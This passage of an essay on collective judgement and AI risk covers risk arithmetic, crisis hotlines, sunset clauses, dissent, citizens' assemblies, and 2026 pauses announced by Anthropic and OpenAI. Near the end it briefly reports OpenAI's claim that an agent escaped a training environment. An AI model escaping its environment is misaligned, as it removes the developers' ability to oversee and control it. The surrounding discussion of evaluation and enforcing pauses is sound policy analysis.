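| The chance that decisions depend on tension is 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The chance that decisions depend on tension is 100% | 1 in 50,000 |
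| Tension adds 0.2 points of risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Tension adds 20 points of risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| The programme removes a ten-thousandth of the tension | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The programme removes a hundredth of the tension | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three at their lowest | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| All three at their highest | 1 in 500 |

A tenfold fall in any input makes the answer ten times smaller, but the inputs can't all rise tenfold. A probability of 50% can only double. An extra 20 percentage points of risk from tension alone would exceed Ord's estimate of about one in six for all existential risks combined. Only the programme's effect on tension could plausibly be ten times larger than assumed, so the optimistic case depends mostly on that number, which also has the weakest evidence.

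Even a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk is valuable. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. But other work on existential risk can look even better by the same arithmetic. If AI poses a 10% risk and $100 million of safety research would remove a thousandth of it, the research would lower the risk by one in 10,000, ten times as much as the peace programme. However, this calculation ignores the programme's effect on nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which is a large part of the case for broad efforts.

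The estimate also assumes that less tension always helps. If the programme had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would fall by four-fifths, to one in 500,000. Timing could matter even more. If the programme needs ten years to take effect and the main decisions about AI are made within three, it will have almost no effect on them.

### Calm for the people who decide

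A much smaller aim is to give particular government bodies and other groups the time, information and composure they need when they have to decide. Schafer and Crichlow found that a group's structure mattered more than the stress it was under, which suggests that this could work even if the world stayed tense. It is also much easier to check whether a cabinet heard objections than whether the world has become more peaceful. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2014) takes this approach and recommends ways for emergency managers to avoid threat rigidity.

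### Hotlines and confidence-building measures

On 27 October 1962, the day the crew of the B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the Arctic. The northern lights had hidden the stars the pilot was using to navigate. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The spy plane got away, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation.

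A hotline lets a government explain what it is doing before the other side acts on a guess. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between the American and Soviet leaders took many hours to arrive, and the two countries agreed on a direct link the following year. In 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The White House used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

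Confidence-building measures serve a similar purpose before a crisis starts by making each side's behaviour easier to predict. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, though relations were also improving for a time. The meetings continued after relations worsened again, which suggests that the agreement did not depend entirely on goodwill.

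A hotline fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after America shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A government may stay silent to show displeasure, or because its officials are afraid to speak before their leader has decided what to say. For this reason, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stressed that America and China need a habit of talking before they face an AI emergency.

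One such measure is the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

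Even with a well-staffed channel, governments can share only what they know, and a company may be the first to learn that its system has misbehaved. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. A similar delay before an alert to Beijing would defeat the channel's purpose.

### Plans made in advance

Governments and companies can also agree in advance that if a model passes a certain test of dangerous ability, its developer will stop training until an outside body has checked its safeguards. When a warning comes, the people in charge then have to decide only whether the model has passed the test, and they have a harder time talking themselves out of acting.

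The best evidence for this comes from studies of individuals. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as deciding to go for a run as soon as you get home from work. People with such plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals, a fairly large effect. But someone who plans to go running wants to run, whereas a company that reaches a costly threshold has a strong motive to decide that the test was faulty or to rewrite the threshold.

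A plan can also reduce the time available for decisions. Germany's war plan in 1914 called for a rapid attack on France through Belgium if war with Russia came. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that France might stay out, asked to send the army only against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, told him it was impossible to rearrange the movement of a million men. The plan, which officers had prepared over years of peace, left their government almost no choice in the crisis. A threshold that triggers a pause for review is therefore much safer than one that triggers an attack or a rush to deploy a rival system.

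### Sunset clauses

Romano wanted crisis laws to include a sunset clause, an expiry date on which the law lapses unless legislators renew it. In 2021 Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin made a general case for such clauses in *Sunsetting as an Adaptive Strategy*, comparing how laws need to adapt with how living systems do. The argument applies well to AI, since any AI law will probably contain mistakes that nobody can yet identify.

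The Patriot Act shows that sunset clauses can lead legislators to end powers granted in a crisis, but don't guarantee it. Congress passed the act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One that stayed temporary was the government's legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice that became public in 2013. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. The deadline mattered because the public had learned something new since the last renewal. Without new information, legislators may renew a law with little scrutiny.

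A good law with an expiry date can also lapse because legislators fail to renew it. America's ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because supporters did not have the votes to renew it. Coffee worries that the financial industry could get rules to lapse this way, and AI companies would have the same opportunity. Legislators could instead require an independent review and a vote by a fixed date, but leave the law in force if the vote never happens. That would keep useful rules from lapsing through neglect, with the drawback that bad rules could also stay in force.

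### Dissent and independent advice

A leader can ask one group member to argue against whatever the others prefer. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. Sincere disagreement seems to help more than assigned disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

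Leaders can also get used to an official dissenter. President Johnson's aide Bill Moyers had doubts about bombing North Vietnam, and Johnson reportedly greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The joke let everyone feel they had considered his objection. A company that appoints a resident sceptic about AI safety could easily come to treat that person the same way.

Outsiders are harder to co-opt, provided they can see what is going on. Amodei has proposed that every leading AI company give evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun working with some. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, objected to Amodei's comparison of this to bank supervision, arguing in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator the company invited in can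 report a problem but cannot make anyone fix it. Still, hearing bad news from an independent evaluator leaves a board better placed to act on it.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people more or less at random and ask them for recommendations on a question. Members get time to hear experts and discuss the question, which voters rarely have. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's near-total ban on abortion, a question politicians had avoided for years. They recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban.

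In a 2019 experiment, James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend of discussion. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the most divisive proposals, while a control group changed much less. However, people who accept such an invitation may be more open-minded than those who refuse, and the participants were not making binding decisions.

An assembly has only as much influence as politicians allow. President Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The assembly's 150 members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

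Assemblies would be of little use in deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, which may take days and a lot of technical knowledge. They are better suited to the questions of value that the jury theorem leaves out, such as how much risk a society should accept for faster medical progress. A government could put those questions to an assembly now, before an emergency, though the answer would not bind anyone in China.

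### AI tools for deliberation and forecasting

AI could itself speed up careful thinking. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system that uses the opinions of a small group to draft a statement its members might all endorse, then revises the draft in response to their criticisms. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Although that preference is modest, a machine can mediate thousands of discussions at once.

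Forecasting tools could help with the other part of collective wisdom, judging what will happen. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a language model made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than a control group's. The model dated from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. However, these forecasts could be scored because the questions resolved within months, and nobody can score forecasts of existential catastrophe that way.

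These tools could also remove the independence that makes groups wise. In the committee of eleven, each member is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 75% of the time. Suppose an AI adviser is right 70% of the time. If each member uses it to improve her own reasoning, reaches 70% herself and still judges independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If they all repeat what it tells them, each member will still improve from 60% to 70%, but the majority will fall from 75% to 70%.

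There is also a conflict of interest when a company's model helps legislators decide how to regulate that company. Legislators could reduce both problems by writing down their own views before consulting models from several developers.

### Buying time in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to make the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend).

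*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for the next stage of work anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The first reader's doubt is reasonable, since outsiders have little way to check whether a pause is real, and it is a good argument for having evaluators inside the company.

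The six-week delay may change little even if Anthropic is entirely sincere about it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the big training run waits.

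Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This interrupts the loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later, according to the project's model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

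Lifland welcomed the waits but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. Amodei rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Calm alone would not settle their disagreement, which is largely about how long it takes to make AI safe.

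OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day, is meant to address the problem of rivals who do not wait. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explained that companies would agree on the limits together and could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI said that it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. Shared limits would spread that burden across companies, as the enforceable agreement does in Armstrong's race model.

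The proposal is not enforceable as written because it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Using a single number is an advantage, but a company can train a model to carry out tasks much better without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might miss some of the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also notes that a slowdown would be difficult to monitor or enforce across the huge computing infrastructure that AI depends on.

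When one company gains time, its own engineers are the first to use it. They could improve security and alignment, which would be worthwhile but would not amount to collective judgement. In a June post quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing".

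Kennedy's advisers made good use of less than a week because they were already assembled, had one question to answer and worked for a president who would act on their answer. No comparable group is ready to use Anthropic's six weeks, which also include Christmas and a change of Congress. The biologists who met at Asilomar had more success because they had asked laboratories everywhere to pause and a major funder could enforce their decisions.

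AI companies could copy some of this without waiting for a treaty. They could schedule their delays together, give the same safety findings to regulators in each country, and set a deadline for an answer. The six-week delay might at least provide practice. If Anthropic publishes what it gave up by stopping and what the extra time achieved, its rivals and their governments will have some evidence to use when they discuss a longer delay.
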